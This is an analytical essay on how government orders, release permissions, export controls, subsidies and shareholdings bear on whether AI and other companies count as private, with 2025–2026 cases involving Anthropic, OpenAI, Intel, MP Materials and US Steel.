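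| Government order | Chip-months in the first year | Share of the year's capacity | Still private? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 serving chips for six months | 0.6 million | 5% | Yes |
| All 400,000 development chips and 200,000 serving chips, for three months | 1.8 million | 15% | Yes |
| The same 600,000 chips for two years | 7.2 million | 60% | No |
| 50,000 chips for a year, with the power to dismiss the chief executive and directors | 0.6 million | 5% | No |

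If the company charges the government its ordinary price, the first order replaces $5 billion of sales to other customers with $5 billion of sales to the government. Its revenue stays at $60 billion, so the order does not change its share of gross world product. The second order delays the next model by three months, but afterwards the directors can return to their own plans.

The third order leaves the company 400,000 chips to serve other customers, which bring in $40 billion a year. But for two years the government decides how the other 600,000 are used, and the company can't use its own chips to develop a new model. It would be selling ageing models while rivals release new ones every few months. The fourth order takes no more capacity than the first but gives the government control through the company's leaders.

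A harder case is an order that takes all 600,000 serving chips for two years but does not cover the development chips. The directors could still choose the next model, but the government would be the company's only customer, and they could not look for another. The statisticians treat such a company as possibly public, and the threshold would exclude it too. The company could get out of this position by buying more chips. With 1.3 million chips in total, the order would take up only 46% of its capacity, and it could sell the output of the extra 300,000 to anyone.

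General Motors' production in the Second World War shows why the capacity test can't settle every case. The government stopped American carmakers from building civilian cars in February 1942, and for more than three years General Motors made almost nothing but war goods. The capacity test alone would have excluded it. But the ban applied to the whole industry, and the company's managers kept their posts and negotiated contracts for the tanks, guns and aircraft they would make. A forecaster could reasonably have called General Motors private in 1943, even though it could not legally sell new cars to the public.

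## Control through permission and pressure

The US government's 1942 ban on civilian car production changed General Motors as much as any order to build tanks. A government can similarly direct an AI company by deciding which models it may release, to whom and when. Officials can also threaten the company with other harm, such as the loss of a large customer. The owners and directors stay in place, and sometimes no law clearly gives officials the power they are using.

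### How a veto can become direction

When officials block a finished model, the company loses money at once because it has already paid for the chips and staff. The larger effect may come earlier, when the company decides what to build. Suppose it can afford only one of two models. The first would earn $10 billion, but managers think it has only a 30% chance of approval. The second would earn $5 billion, and they think it has a 90% chance. On average the first is worth $3 billion and the second $4.5 billion, so the risk of refusal leads the company to build the second, even though officials never ordered it to.

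Drug companies also avoid developing medicines they expect to fail, because the US Food and Drug Administration won't let them sell a new medicine until they have shown that it is safe and effective. This doesn't make Pfizer part of the government, because the agency applies a published standard to every company and Pfizer decides which diseases to work on.

An order aimed at a single company doesn't make that company public either. The Federal Aviation Administration grounded Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2019, after two crashes, and did not clear it to fly again until November 2020. Boeing stopped building the aircraft for several months and lost billions of dollars. But Boeing's engineers designed the repairs, its board dismissed the chief executive, and it kept selling other aircraft. This fits the statisticians' rule that regulation amounts to control only when it dictates how a company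 does business.

For an AI company, it matters whether officials decided a single outcome, such as the release date of one model, or set the company's general policy.

### Soft nationalisation

Some AI governance researchers expect the US government to gain control mainly through measures like these, adding more as its national security worries grow. They call this process soft nationalisation and list thirteen kinds of measure, or "levers", each with weaker and stronger versions. The last column of this table applies the exclusion to the stronger version.

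| Lever | Weaker version | Stronger version | Would the stronger version give control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Monitoring data for officials | Officials stationed in the company | No, if they only watch |
| Management | Government advisers | Government-appointed executives or board majority | Yes |
| Joint projects | One-off contracts | Merger into a federal agency | Yes |
| Development | Reports on large training runs | Licences or bans | Only if officials can pick and choose |
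| Customers | A list of major customers | A state agency as sole distributor | Yes |
| Uses | Reports on how people use models | A state agency that decides every use | Yes |
| Computing | Reports on chips | State ownership of the main computing clusters | Probably |
| Staff | Security clearances | Government allocation of key researchers | Probably |
| Research | Secrecy for some results | State ownership of the inventions | If it covers the main models |
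| Cybersecurity | Incident reports | Compulsory tests by government agencies | No |
| Containment | Testing in isolation | A federal off switch | Only if officials can use it at will |
| Shares | A minority stake | Purchase of the whole company | Yes |
| Profit and tax | Limits on moving profits abroad | Caps on investors' returns | No |

The researchers expect the government to combine several measures. In one of their scenarios, set in 2029, China makes a breakthrough in autonomous weapons. The US government then requires AI companies to devote substantial resources to military work and key staff to get security clearances, and it restricts the sharing of research abroad. It also puts representatives on the companies' boards and requires permits for advanced chips. None of these steps alone would clearly give the government control of a company. Together they would affect the company's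 products, staff, research and computing, and might leave its directors few important decisions to make.

The researchers think full nationalisation is unlikely, partly because American policymakers believe that private competition produces faster innovation and would fear losing the country's lead. It would also be very hard, because several of the companies were already worth more than $1 trillion and an AI laboratory inside a company like Google is closely tied to the rest of the business. Above all, the government could probably meet its security goals without owning the companies. The researchers still allow for a takeover as a last resort. In another scenario, the government buys a biotech start-up whose AI makes it easy to design biological weapons.

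The argument about cost has become stronger, given what Anthropic alone would now cost. The term "soft nationalisation" is less useful. One reader objected that governments regulate most industries heavily without nationalising them even softly, and the researchers agreed that the label is a poor fit for monitoring and oversight. A forecaster could reasonably give soft nationalisation in this broad sense a 90% chance and still expect the exclusion to remove no companies.

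### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

The list does not include punishing a company through government purchasing, which the Pentagon did to Anthropic in 2026 after threatening to use the Defense Production Act. According to Anthropic's account in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the Pentagon had been demanding to use Claude for "all lawful uses" since September 2025, and the company had dropped every restriction except the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

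On 27 February 2026, Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and that no military contractor could do any business with it. Taken literally, this ban was by far the most dangerous part of the announcement for Anthropic, because the company buys computing power from Google and Amazon, which both work for the military.

The Pentagon relied on two laws, as the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026) explains, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. In California, a federal judge temporarily blocked the designation under the first law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, on 26 March. On 27 August the same judge permanently struck down that designation and Hegseth's order to contractors. The judge found that the Pentagon had violated Anthropic's rights to free speech and due process.

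The second law, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the designation under this law by two votes to one. The majority rejected Anthropic's argument that the government needed to show malice. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) describes the majority's test as whether a supplier could deny, disrupt or limit functions that the government considers necessary. The judges found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory push updates to it, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

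This reading would cover many suppliers, since almost any software company can update its product and sets conditions on its use. Anthropic's lawyer had argued that a government unhappy with a model could simply not buy it (Bloomberg, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, 2026). Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and the government opposed this on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) says the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

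Contractors therefore still can't use Claude in the defence work that the second designation covers. But the measure affected only what the Pentagon and its suppliers would buy. Anthropic is not under government control, because it could refuse the Pentagon and keep its two restrictions while its annualized revenue more than tripled, from $14 billion in February to more than $47 billion in May, by the company's own figures.

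Hegseth's wider order could have led to a different answer. If the courts had let him cut Anthropic off from its cloud providers, the company would have had to accept his terms or stop serving most of its customers. He could then have used the same threat to influence the company's next decision.

### Eighteen days without Fable and Mythos

On 9 June Anthropic released two closely related models, Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5 for a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. Three days later the Department of Commerce required Anthropic to deny both models to "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States". Anthropic switched them off for everyone, presumably because it could not quickly check its customers' nationality. The models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days (Rasser, 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI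 Down*).

The department has not widely publicised its legal basis. The most likely one is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, because the rules under that law treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States as an export. The government's version of events comes from Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, who said that officials found someone had bypassed a model's safeguards, that Anthropic refused to withdraw the model, and that the company was under export controls within two hours, according to Stan (2026), in *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*.

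The government relaxed the ban in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to a small set of government-approved organisations, according to Stratfor, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. For those few days, officials chose the customers for one of the company's most advanced products.

This intervention was severe but narrow. The controls covered two models, and Anthropic still decided what to train next and what to charge. Losing all its sales for those 18 days would have cost Anthropic about $2.3 billion at its May rate, or 5% of a year's revenue. The actual loss was surely much smaller, because it could still sell its older models.

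Repeated delays would do more harm. If a new model normally stays ahead of its rivals for 60 days, an 18-day delay removes 30% of that time. Such a delay could decide which company leads if it applied to only one developer, but it would leave the ranking much as it was if it applied to all of them.

Export permission also matters for forecasts of world dominance. The United States produces a little over a quarter of gross world product, so a company that could sell only to Americans could not account for half of the world's output unless the American economy first grew to at least that size. Washington could therefore prevent an American company from dominating the world economy by denying it export permission, without controlling the company. The forecast would then resolve as no even though the exclusion for government control did not apply.

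### From a voluntary framework to a threat

On 2 June, ten days before the export controls, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created a voluntary system for reviewing advanced models. Security agencies were to build a classified test of models' hacking abilities. Developers could then ask whether an unreleased model was powerful enough to qualify for review (Reddy 2026, *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*). Section 3(c) rules out using the order to create mandatory licensing, but *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, pointed out that a mandatory system would need a test of this kind.

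OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was the next large release. On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still unavailable, OpenAI offered it only to a small group of partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the government had asked for it instead of the open launch the company had planned. Accounts differ on how much say officials had over the partners. OpenAI said it had told the government about their participation, while Stratfor said the government had vetted them. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026).

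OpenAI said that this kind of process should not become the long-term default. It had complied without a formal order, two weeks after seeing what had happened to Anthropic. The government still decided only how widely OpenAI could sell one model for 12 days.

The administration finished the voluntary framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. In *The Many Open Questions*, published in the legal magazine Lawfare, Conner (2026) wrote that the framework was still secret in mid-October, and that outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether companies under it could share models with foreign governments. He called the system de facto licensing. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, had reached much the same conclusion in June, so the criticism does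 not come only from the president's opponents.

On 29 September Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page of voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and outside evaluation (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). The signatories were Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. On 3 December the companies agreed to set up an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by the end of the year. They also aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027 (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026).

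The accord affects how the companies are run more than a delayed launch does, since it deals with their boards. But the announced commitments don't give officials the right to choose the committee's members or block a model. They resemble the audit rules that listed companies follow, except that no law enforces the commitments.

In October a White House official described export controls as a possible "stick" for companies that don't cooperate. In an interview with the technology news site The Information, Michael agreed that this was an appropriate use of export controls and said that the executive branch had many other tools, including the Justice Department. He is a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, a federal task force that Trump created that month, and manages its relations with AI companies.

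How much the threat of export controls can influence companies depends on what cooperation means. The task force has told companies to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). If that is all it wants, export controls would be a harsh penalty for breaking an ordinary rule. If cooperation means doing whatever officials ask, the threat could influence almost any decision a company makes. In early November Michael promised that a list of the laws that apply to AI companies would come "in the next week or two" (The Straits Times, *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*), but a month later it had apparently not appeared.

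### Why unwritten powers are different

The comparison with medicines and aircraft fails here. A drug company can read the standard, run its trials and sue if the agency ignores the results. An AI company that faces a secret framework doesn't know what would satisfy officials, so it has a reason to please them in general. If officials only make a request, as with GPT-5.6, a court may have no formal decision to review. They could also ask for something unrelated in return for approval, such as a change in how a model answers political questions.

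They could also favour one company over another. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank critical of Trump, described a hypothetical case in which a president holds back one company's model but lets through a rival's in which his family has invested. Companies may also have reasons to join. Just Security, an online law journal, argued that the order could give more power to both the industry and the White House. A developer that officials trust might get approval in days while a newcomer waits for months, so a permission system could help a private company become dominant.

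A draft bill that Anthropic has shared with members of Congress shows how narrow a power written into law could be. The government could block a model only if it was likely to soon cause over $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. Only the Department of Commerce could act, and it would have to ask a federal judge, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Anthropic has an interest in limiting the government's power over it, and the thresholds may be too high to stop some dangerous models. But a company under such a law would still be private, because officials could not use the power for any other purpose.

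The objection is right that a few open-ended powers can give a government more control than many published rules can, but this doesn't show that the US government already controls these companies. The test should be what officials obtain with their powers. If, over a year or so, they used their power over model releases to settle most of a company's important decisions, such as what it trains, whom it sells to and who runs it, forecasts of private economic power should exclude that company even if every step was formally voluntary. The cases from 2026 fall far short of that. Officials delayed or restricted a few models for less than three weeks each, and no public evidence shows that they chose what Anthropic or OpenAI would build next.

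This test can miss successful pressure, which leaves little evidence. A company that drops a project because it expects a refusal will rarely announce it. Forecasters should be less sure that a company is private when the rules are secret.

### Informal direction in China

China combines published rules with much more informal direction. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI services to the Chinese public have had to follow national rules, including a ban on content that threatens state power. Services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. This is a written form of release permission, but it covers the whole industry, so it does not by itself make any developer public rather than private.

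The Communist Party also operates inside companies. Its constitution requires a party organisation wherever at least three party members work, and Chinese company law requires companies to support its activities. In state-owned companies, party committees discuss major decisions before managers take them. Their formal role is weaker in private companies, where they are supposed to guide the company and make sure it obeys the law but have no general right to appoint its executives. ByteDance, which makes the Doubao chatbot, has a party committee, as do Alibaba and Tencent.

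The state can put heavy pressure on a private company, as it did with ByteDance and Ant Group. In April 2018 regulators ordered ByteDance to close a popular app for sharing jokes. ByteDance's founder publicly apologised, promised to strengthen the party's role in the company, and said it would increase its content reviewers from 6,000 to 10,000. In November 2020 regulators stopped the share sale of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, two days before trading was due to begin. Ant's founder, Jack Ma, had recently criticised the regulators in a speech. He gave up control of Ant in January 2023, during a restructuring that regulators had demanded.

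The evidence about the development of AI models is thinner. In March 2025 newspapers reported, mostly from unnamed sources, that officials had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, and that some employees of the developer DeepSeek had handed in their passports. That August there were similar reports that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on chips from Huawei, a Chinese company, instead of Nvidia's. The training reportedly failed, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training.

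If the reports are accurate, the travel limits restricted what staff could do but did not determine what they worked on. The advice about chips came closer to setting general policy, since computing is a developer's largest choice after the model itself. Yet DeepSeek could apparently abandon the plan when it didn't work, which suggests advice more than command, though officials may have agreed to the change. Chinese state bodies also hold shares with special rights in units of some technology companies, which gives them a more formal kind of influence.

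For a forecast, it is better to treat ByteDance, Alibaba and DeepSeek as private until there is evidence that officials regularly make their main decisions, though this classification is much less certain than it is for OpenAI or Anthropic. No public evidence shows a party committee overruling managers at a leading private developer about which model to train or release. Many observers infer that a committee could, because a Chinese company has little hope of winning in court against the party. That inference is reasonable, and the statisticians' definition depends on what a government is able to decide, whether or not it does. But the same reasoning would classify nearly every large Chinese company as public, including ones that compete fiercely with each other and set their own prices.

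## Subsidies, contracts and guarantees

A subsidised company still counts as private mainly because it is usually free to turn the money down, though it becomes less free to do so as it comes to rely on the payments. A company that ignores a government that only funds it can lose the money, whereas a Chinese company that ignores officials' advice can lose its right to operate.

### What governments ask for in return

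Public money reaches companies in five main forms.

| Form | Usual conditions | What the government can do if the company breaks them |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | Finish a named project by set dates, and limit some activities abroad | Hold back later payments or demand the money back |
| Tax relief | Meet criteria that apply to every company, such as an amount invested | Collect the unpaid tax, with interest |
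| Cheap loan or guarantee | Limit other debts, pledge assets and share accounts | Demand early repayment or claim the assets |
| Public computing power | Use the chips for an approved project and a fixed time | Cut off access |
| Purchase contract | Deliver what the contract describes, under its security rules | Withhold payment, cancel, or bar the company from new contracts |

Most of these conditions concern the project and leave the rest of the company alone. Some reach further. A chipmaker that accepts a grant under the American CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 may have to repay all of it if it expands advanced production in China within ten years. That removes one strategic choice, but the company still picks its own products, prices and executives. (In 2025 the government converted Intel's grants into shares, which raises different questions.)

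Tax relief gives officials the least influence, because a law sets the criteria and the tax office can't turn away a company that meets them. Lenders have little influence over a borrower until it is about to miss a payment, when they have a lot. Public computing power may give officials the most influence from day to day. In 2025 India chose the start-up Sarvam to build a national language model and gave it the use of 4,096 Nvidia chips for six months. If officials had taken the chips back halfway through training, Sarvam would have had to find replacements immediately or stop training.

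A company that sells to the US government can lose its contract even if it meets every condition. The government can cancel most of its contracts whenever it likes, paying only for work already done and the cost of winding up.

Governments often ask for less in return for their support than they could. Observer's *Nvidia’s Governance Gaps* (2026), an opinion piece, put American commitments since January 2025 at $30.8 billion, in 49 purchases of shares or similar stakes. It criticized Washington for being cautious about imposing conditions.

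### The dependence ratio

One simple measure of a company's reliance on a government is the share of its total income that comes from that government, including subsidies. A company with $9 billion in sales, $1 billion of them to the government, and a $1 billion government grant gets $2 billion of its $10 billion income from the government, or 20%.

In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon gave four AI developers contracts worth up to $200 million each. The table assumes the Pentagon spent the full amount in one year.

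| Company | Revenue in 2025 | Dependence ratio from the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, Google's parent | $403 billion | 0.05% |
| OpenAI | about $13 billion | 1.5% |
| Anthropic | $4.6 billion | 4.3% |
| xAI, without the social network X | about $0.4 billion | 47% |

The xAI figure is the least reliable because it scales up a single quarter's leaked revenue. Including revenue from X, which belonged to the same group, would bring the ratio below 10%. All four ratios are upper limits. Anthropic's contract ran for two years, so spreading its value over both would halve the company's ratio, and the Pentagon committed only about $2 million to OpenAI when it signed.

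Suppose an AI company takes in $10 billion a year, $8 billion of it from a defence ministry, and spends $9 billion. If the ministry stopped paying, the company would lose $7 billion a year until it cut its costs or found new customers. With $3.5 billion in the bank, it could cover those losses for six months.

| Question | Anthropic with its 2025 contract | Company with 80% of its income from one ministry |
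|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and removes the leaders? | People outside the government | The shareholders, but the ministry could demand a change |
| Who decides on training, releases, sales and prices? | The company | The company on paper, but the ministry's needs come first |
| Who can override the board? | Nobody in government, by virtue of the contract | Nobody formally, but the board has six months to live without the ministry |
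| Who receives the profit? | The shareholders | The shareholders, but the ministry can bargain it away |

Anthropic is clearly private, and it proved this in 2026 by refusing the Pentagon's terms and losing the work. Whether the imagined company is private depends on who else could buy its model. If the model would also suit banks and hospitals, the directors could probably replace enough of the income to survive, and the company should count as private. If the model is secret and nobody else may legally buy it, the ministry can decide nearly everything by threatening to stop buying. The exclusion should then apply, even though the ministry holds no shares and has no written right to give orders.

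The ministry's bargaining power also depends on its alternatives. Its threat to leave would be much less convincing if it needed two years to replace the model.

A high ratio is therefore a reason to look more closely, but it does not prove that the government controls the company. Lockheed Martin makes roughly 70% of its sales to the US government, yet its board chooses its chief executive and the company decides which contracts to bid for. But a customer that large can ask for things that have little to do with the goods it buys. In January 2026 President Trump told the Pentagon to seek terms in new contracts that would stop defence companies from buying back their shares while the companies were performing badly.

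Dependence on one government should also fall as a company approaches economic dominance. If a company took in $60 trillion a year, half of today's gross world product, its dependence ratio would be only 12% even if the US government spent its whole budget of about $7 trillion on it. Government budgets might grow enormously after AGI, but if they stay near their present share of the economy, a company that relies mainly on one government's purchases would be too small to dominate the world economy.

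### MP Materials

MP Materials receives several kinds of government support. It is the only American company that mines rare earths, according to *MP Materials Corporation-Department of Defense Partnership* (Kannan, Handler and Lange, 2025). These metals go into the strong magnets in motors, drones and missiles, and China dominates their supply.

In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to buy $400 million of preferred shares in MP Materials, convertible into ordinary shares, and to lend the company $150 million (MP Materials, 2025). It also received the right to buy more shares at $30.03 each. If it converted all its preferred shares and bought all the additional ones, it would own about 15% of the company, enough to make it the largest shareholder, according to Mining Weekly's *MP Materials lands multibillion-dollar Pentagon deal* (2025). The Pentagon also promised, for ten years, a minimum price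 of $110 a kilogram for the company's main product, an oxide of neodymium and praseodymium, and a buyer for every magnet from a planned factory.

The price floor leaves the managers almost entirely free. The floor was more than $40 above the Chinese benchmark price at the time, and the government pays the difference whether the company sells the oxide or stores it, according to Argus Media's *US DoD to invest $400mn in rare earth producer MP* (2025). The company can therefore look for the best customer without worrying much about the price.

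The company also depends less on the price floor than one might expect. MP Materials (2026) reports receiving $17.6 million under it in the second quarter of 2026, or 14% of its income, and $8.1 million, or 5%, in the third. The payments fell from about $21 to $8 per kilogram of oxide produced because the market price had risen towards the floor.

These ratios leave out indirect dependence on government. In the third quarter the company also made one $31.6 million sale to an American aerospace and defence customer, whose money may come largely from the Pentagon. Counting that sale as government money would raise the ratio from 5% to 25%. Either figure is valid, but forecasters comparing companies should count such sales the same way for each.

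The loan binds the managers more than the price floor does, since it is for equipment to separate heavy rare earths at the company's Californian mine. The guaranteed purchases bind them most. The company must build a large factory, and in return the Pentagon will ensure for ten years that defence or commercial customers buy everything the factory makes. The Pentagon also guarantees the factory an operating profit (before depreciation) of at least $140 million a year, rising by 2% annually, and shares in the gains above that. The profit guarantee adds up to about $1.5 billion over the ten years, which managers would find very hard to give up to build something else.

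Statisticians also ask whether anyone but the government would lend to a company. JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs committed $1 billion for the factory, which suggests the company is independent of the government. But the Pentagon's guarantee of sales probably made the banks much more willing to lend, which weakens this evidence.

By the four questions, MP Materials is still private. Its founder, James Litinsky, remains chairman and chief executive, and the Pentagon's potential stake is too small for it to choose the board alone. The managers choose who buys the existing plants' output, and they signed a $500 million magnet deal with Apple within days of their deal with the Pentagon. No published term gives officials a general power to overrule the directors. The government shares in the profit, but that alone doesn't give it control.

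The new factory is harder to classify. If the Pentagon ends up choosing most of the factory's customers, the output should count as the state's, under the same rule that separates a contractor's government project from its commercial business. The rest of the company would still count as private.

### The "national champions"

On 15 November 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that the Trump administration would name more than two dozen AI "national champions", including Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Stan (2026), in *Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to be AI ‘national champions’*, the aim was to help them win business abroad against Chinese rivals. CNA's *Trump administration to name Nvidia, other AI firms as US 'national champions'* noted that Reuters could not immediately verify the report.

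The next day the Commerce Department named 33 groups of companies under its export programme, which now uses "Super Intelligence" in its name instead of "AI". Each group offers foreign buyers a complete package, from chips to applications. Selection can bring diplomatic support, faster export reviews and priority referrals for federal financing, according to *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026). The Journal's sources may have meant this announcement, since they expected the commerce secretary to announce similar packages that week. But three days later Stan still described the champions as yet to be named.

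The programme's rules contain very little state control, despite what the label suggests. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) requires Americans to own and control at least 51% of any company whose AI model is in a standard package, with some flexibility for models that anyone can download. The agency excludes companies from hostile countries and expects at least 51% of the hardware's value to be American. It does not ask for board seats or a say over prices, and selection does not guarantee a loan or an export licence.

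The same rules already use "National Champion Enterprises" in a different sense, to mean foreign companies that supply the main hardware or the AI models in a package for their own country. A French developer could qualify in a package for France, but OpenAI, as a US company, could not qualify at all.

Faster export reviews are probably the most valuable benefit and the one officials could most easily use as a threat. A company that had built its foreign business around quick approvals would lose a lot if the government moved it to the back of the queue. But that would be control through permission, and the label alone does not take a company out of a forecast of private economic power.

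### Guarantees and the expectation of rescue

A government guarantee can be worth billions to a company even if the government never pays anything. Suppose a company borrows $100 billion for data centres. Lenders want 9% interest, but they accept 5% if the government promises to repay them if the company fails. The promise saves the company $4 billion a year, but its dependence ratio stays at zero because the government has paid it nothing. Adding the $4 billion to both the numerator and the denominator, as if it were a grant, measures the company's dependence more accurately.

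This kind of promise caused an argument in November 2025. OpenAI planned to spend about $1.4 trillion on computing over eight years and had annualized revenue of around $20 billion. On 5 November its finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested at a conference that the government could "backstop" the borrowing. She withdrew the word within hours. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, replied the next day that there would be "no federal bailout for AI", because other developers could replace any that failed. Altman said OpenAI neither had nor wanted guarantees for its data centres, though it had discussed them for American chip factories.

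The two were less distinct than the denials suggested. In October OpenAI had asked the government to extend a 35% tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres and server production. On $100 billion of eligible spending, the credit would be worth $35 billion. A subsidy that large would still leave OpenAI's directors in charge, and rival companies could claim it too.

Critics of guarantees worry about what economists call a soft budget constraint. The Hungarian economist János Kornai introduced the term to describe state companies under socialism, which overspent because they expected the government to cover their losses. Private companies can behave the same way. Suppose a project costs $100 billion and has a 40% chance of returning $200 billion and a 60% chance of returning nothing. Its average return is $80 billion, so a careful company would refuse it. If the company expects the state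 to pay back $60 billion after a failure, its average return rises to $116 billion, which is more than the project costs. The state loses $36 billion on average, and the company and the state together still lose $20 billion.

A company that expects the government to rescue it can take bigger risks to grow than its rivals can. If it succeeds, it becomes larger while remaining private. If it fails, the government may have to take it over, as it took over General Motors, and forecasts of private dominance would then exclude it. Sacks's argument that other developers could replace a failed one is strongest while there are several of similar size. It would be hard to believe about a company that produced a tenth of the country's output.

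A company that large may also direct the government. If the government can't let its largest employer or taxpayer fail, the right to cancel the company's subsidy is of little use. Promises of investment can already attract political support. In *Trump is betting his presidency on AI. Can he sell it?* (Smith, 2025), an administration official says that Trump's interest in AI grew when he saw how much more AI companies could spend than carmakers. If such a company wrote the terms of its own support, a forecaster who looked only at the size of the subsidy might wrongly guess that the state controlled the company.

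## Government shareholdings

A government that supports a company can ask for shares in return, as the United States did with Intel in 2025. The rights that come with such shares vary a lot between deals.

### Income, votes and special rights

A share can carry income, votes and special rights. The income is a portion of any dividends, plus the sale price if the owner sells the share. Shareholders vote to elect directors and to approve large decisions such as mergers. Special rights are any other rights that the company's articles or a contract attach to the share, such as a veto or a board seat.

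Companies can separate these rights almost however they like. Suppose a company has 100 shares. The founder owns 20 that carry ten votes each, and the other 80 carry one vote each, for a total of 280 votes. If the state owns 40 of those 80 shares, it gets 40% of the dividends but has only 14% of the votes, while the founder gets 20% of the dividends and has 71% of the votes. The exclusion depends only on the votes and the special rights.

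### Intel

On 22 August 2025 the US government agreed to buy 433.3 million new shares in the chipmaker Intel at $20.47 each, a 9.9% stake for $8.9 billion. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration eyes Nvidia equity stake amid China chip security concerns*, the money came from federal support that Intel had already won but not yet received.

The government is Intel's largest shareholder, but under the terms Intel announced, it has no seat on the board and no special right to information. It also promised to vote with the board on anything that needs shareholders' approval, with limited exceptions.

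The promise strengthens the directors against other shareholders. An investor who wants to replace them would normally need more than half of the votes. If none of the exceptions applies, 9.9% of the votes are already on the board's side, so the investor needs more than 50 of the remaining 90.1 percentage points, or about 55% of the other shareholders' votes. Intel warned in a filing that the deal "reduces the voting and other governance rights of stockholders", as TechRepublic's *US Government Secures 10% Stake in Intel in an Unprecedented Deal* noted.

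The government also received a five-year warrant to buy up to another 5% of Intel at $20 a share. It can use the warrant only if Intel stops owning at least 51% of its foundry business, which makes chips for other companies. Mint valued the government's Intel shares at roughly $41 billion in October 2026, which implies a price of about $95 each. At that price, using the warrant would transfer about $18 billion from the other shareholders to the government. Intel's board can still sell the foundry business, but the warrant is a strong deterrent.

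The published terms do not show how the government got Intel to agree. *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder* (Primack, 2026) reports that, according to Intel board papers in an unsealed shareholder lawsuit, a Commerce Department lawyer warned Intel's finance chief against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". The papers also record advice that "rejection will have consequences". Intel's full meeting notes remain under seal, so it is unclear how much this influenced the directors.

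If the papers are accurate, the government forced a major decision on Intel before it owned any shares. Its power came from grants it had not yet paid and from other actions it could take against the company. But Intel should count as private, because this was one decision and there is no public evidence that officials have since chosen its products, prices or leaders. President Trump had called for the chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign days before the deal, but Tan stayed.

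### US Steel's golden share

The government's golden share in US Steel is almost the reverse of its Intel holding. It pays no dividends and gives the government no part of the company's value, but it carries many vetoes. Without the president's consent, US Steel can't move its headquarters from Pittsburgh, change its name, cut the investment its Japanese owner promised, move production or jobs abroad, or close certain plants before agreed dates. The government can also appoint one independent director.

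Officials have already used this power. In September 2025 US Steel planned to stop processing steel at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, while continuing to pay the workers. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told the company that the president would use the golden share to block the plan, and the company dropped it.

Almost all of these vetoes let the government stop US Steel from shrinking or leaving. They do not let it decide which steel the company makes, what it charges or who its customers are, and the company's owner, Nippon Steel, still chooses most of the directors. US Steel therefore counts as private, though it is a closer case than Intel. A veto over plant closures can also be expensive for a declining business, which has to keep paying for capacity it doesn't want.

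The same kind of share could be far more powerful at an AI company because, as with the Dutch order over Nexperia, a developer would need permission much more often than a manufacturer. If the share covered releases, large training runs and major computing contracts, the directors could do very little without officials' consent. When *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (Deutscher, 2026) discussed possible state holdings in AI developers, it was unclear whether officials would seek anything like the US Steel arrangement.

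### The rest of the portfolio

Intel and US Steel are part of a much larger set of holdings. According to Mint, the second Trump administration had announced 43 deals involving shares or warrants by October 2026, which the Council on Foreign Relations valued at about $30 billion. They included 14 in semiconductors, at least 16 in metals, minerals and other natural resources, and nine in quantum computing, most of which had yet to close.

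Other counts differ. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, counted 41 companies, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. In February, the Center for Strategic and International Studies had put the government's commitments at only about $10 billion, most of it for Intel. New deals explain some of the difference. Some probably also comes from what each organisation counted, since one company can make several deals and a warrant may never become a share.

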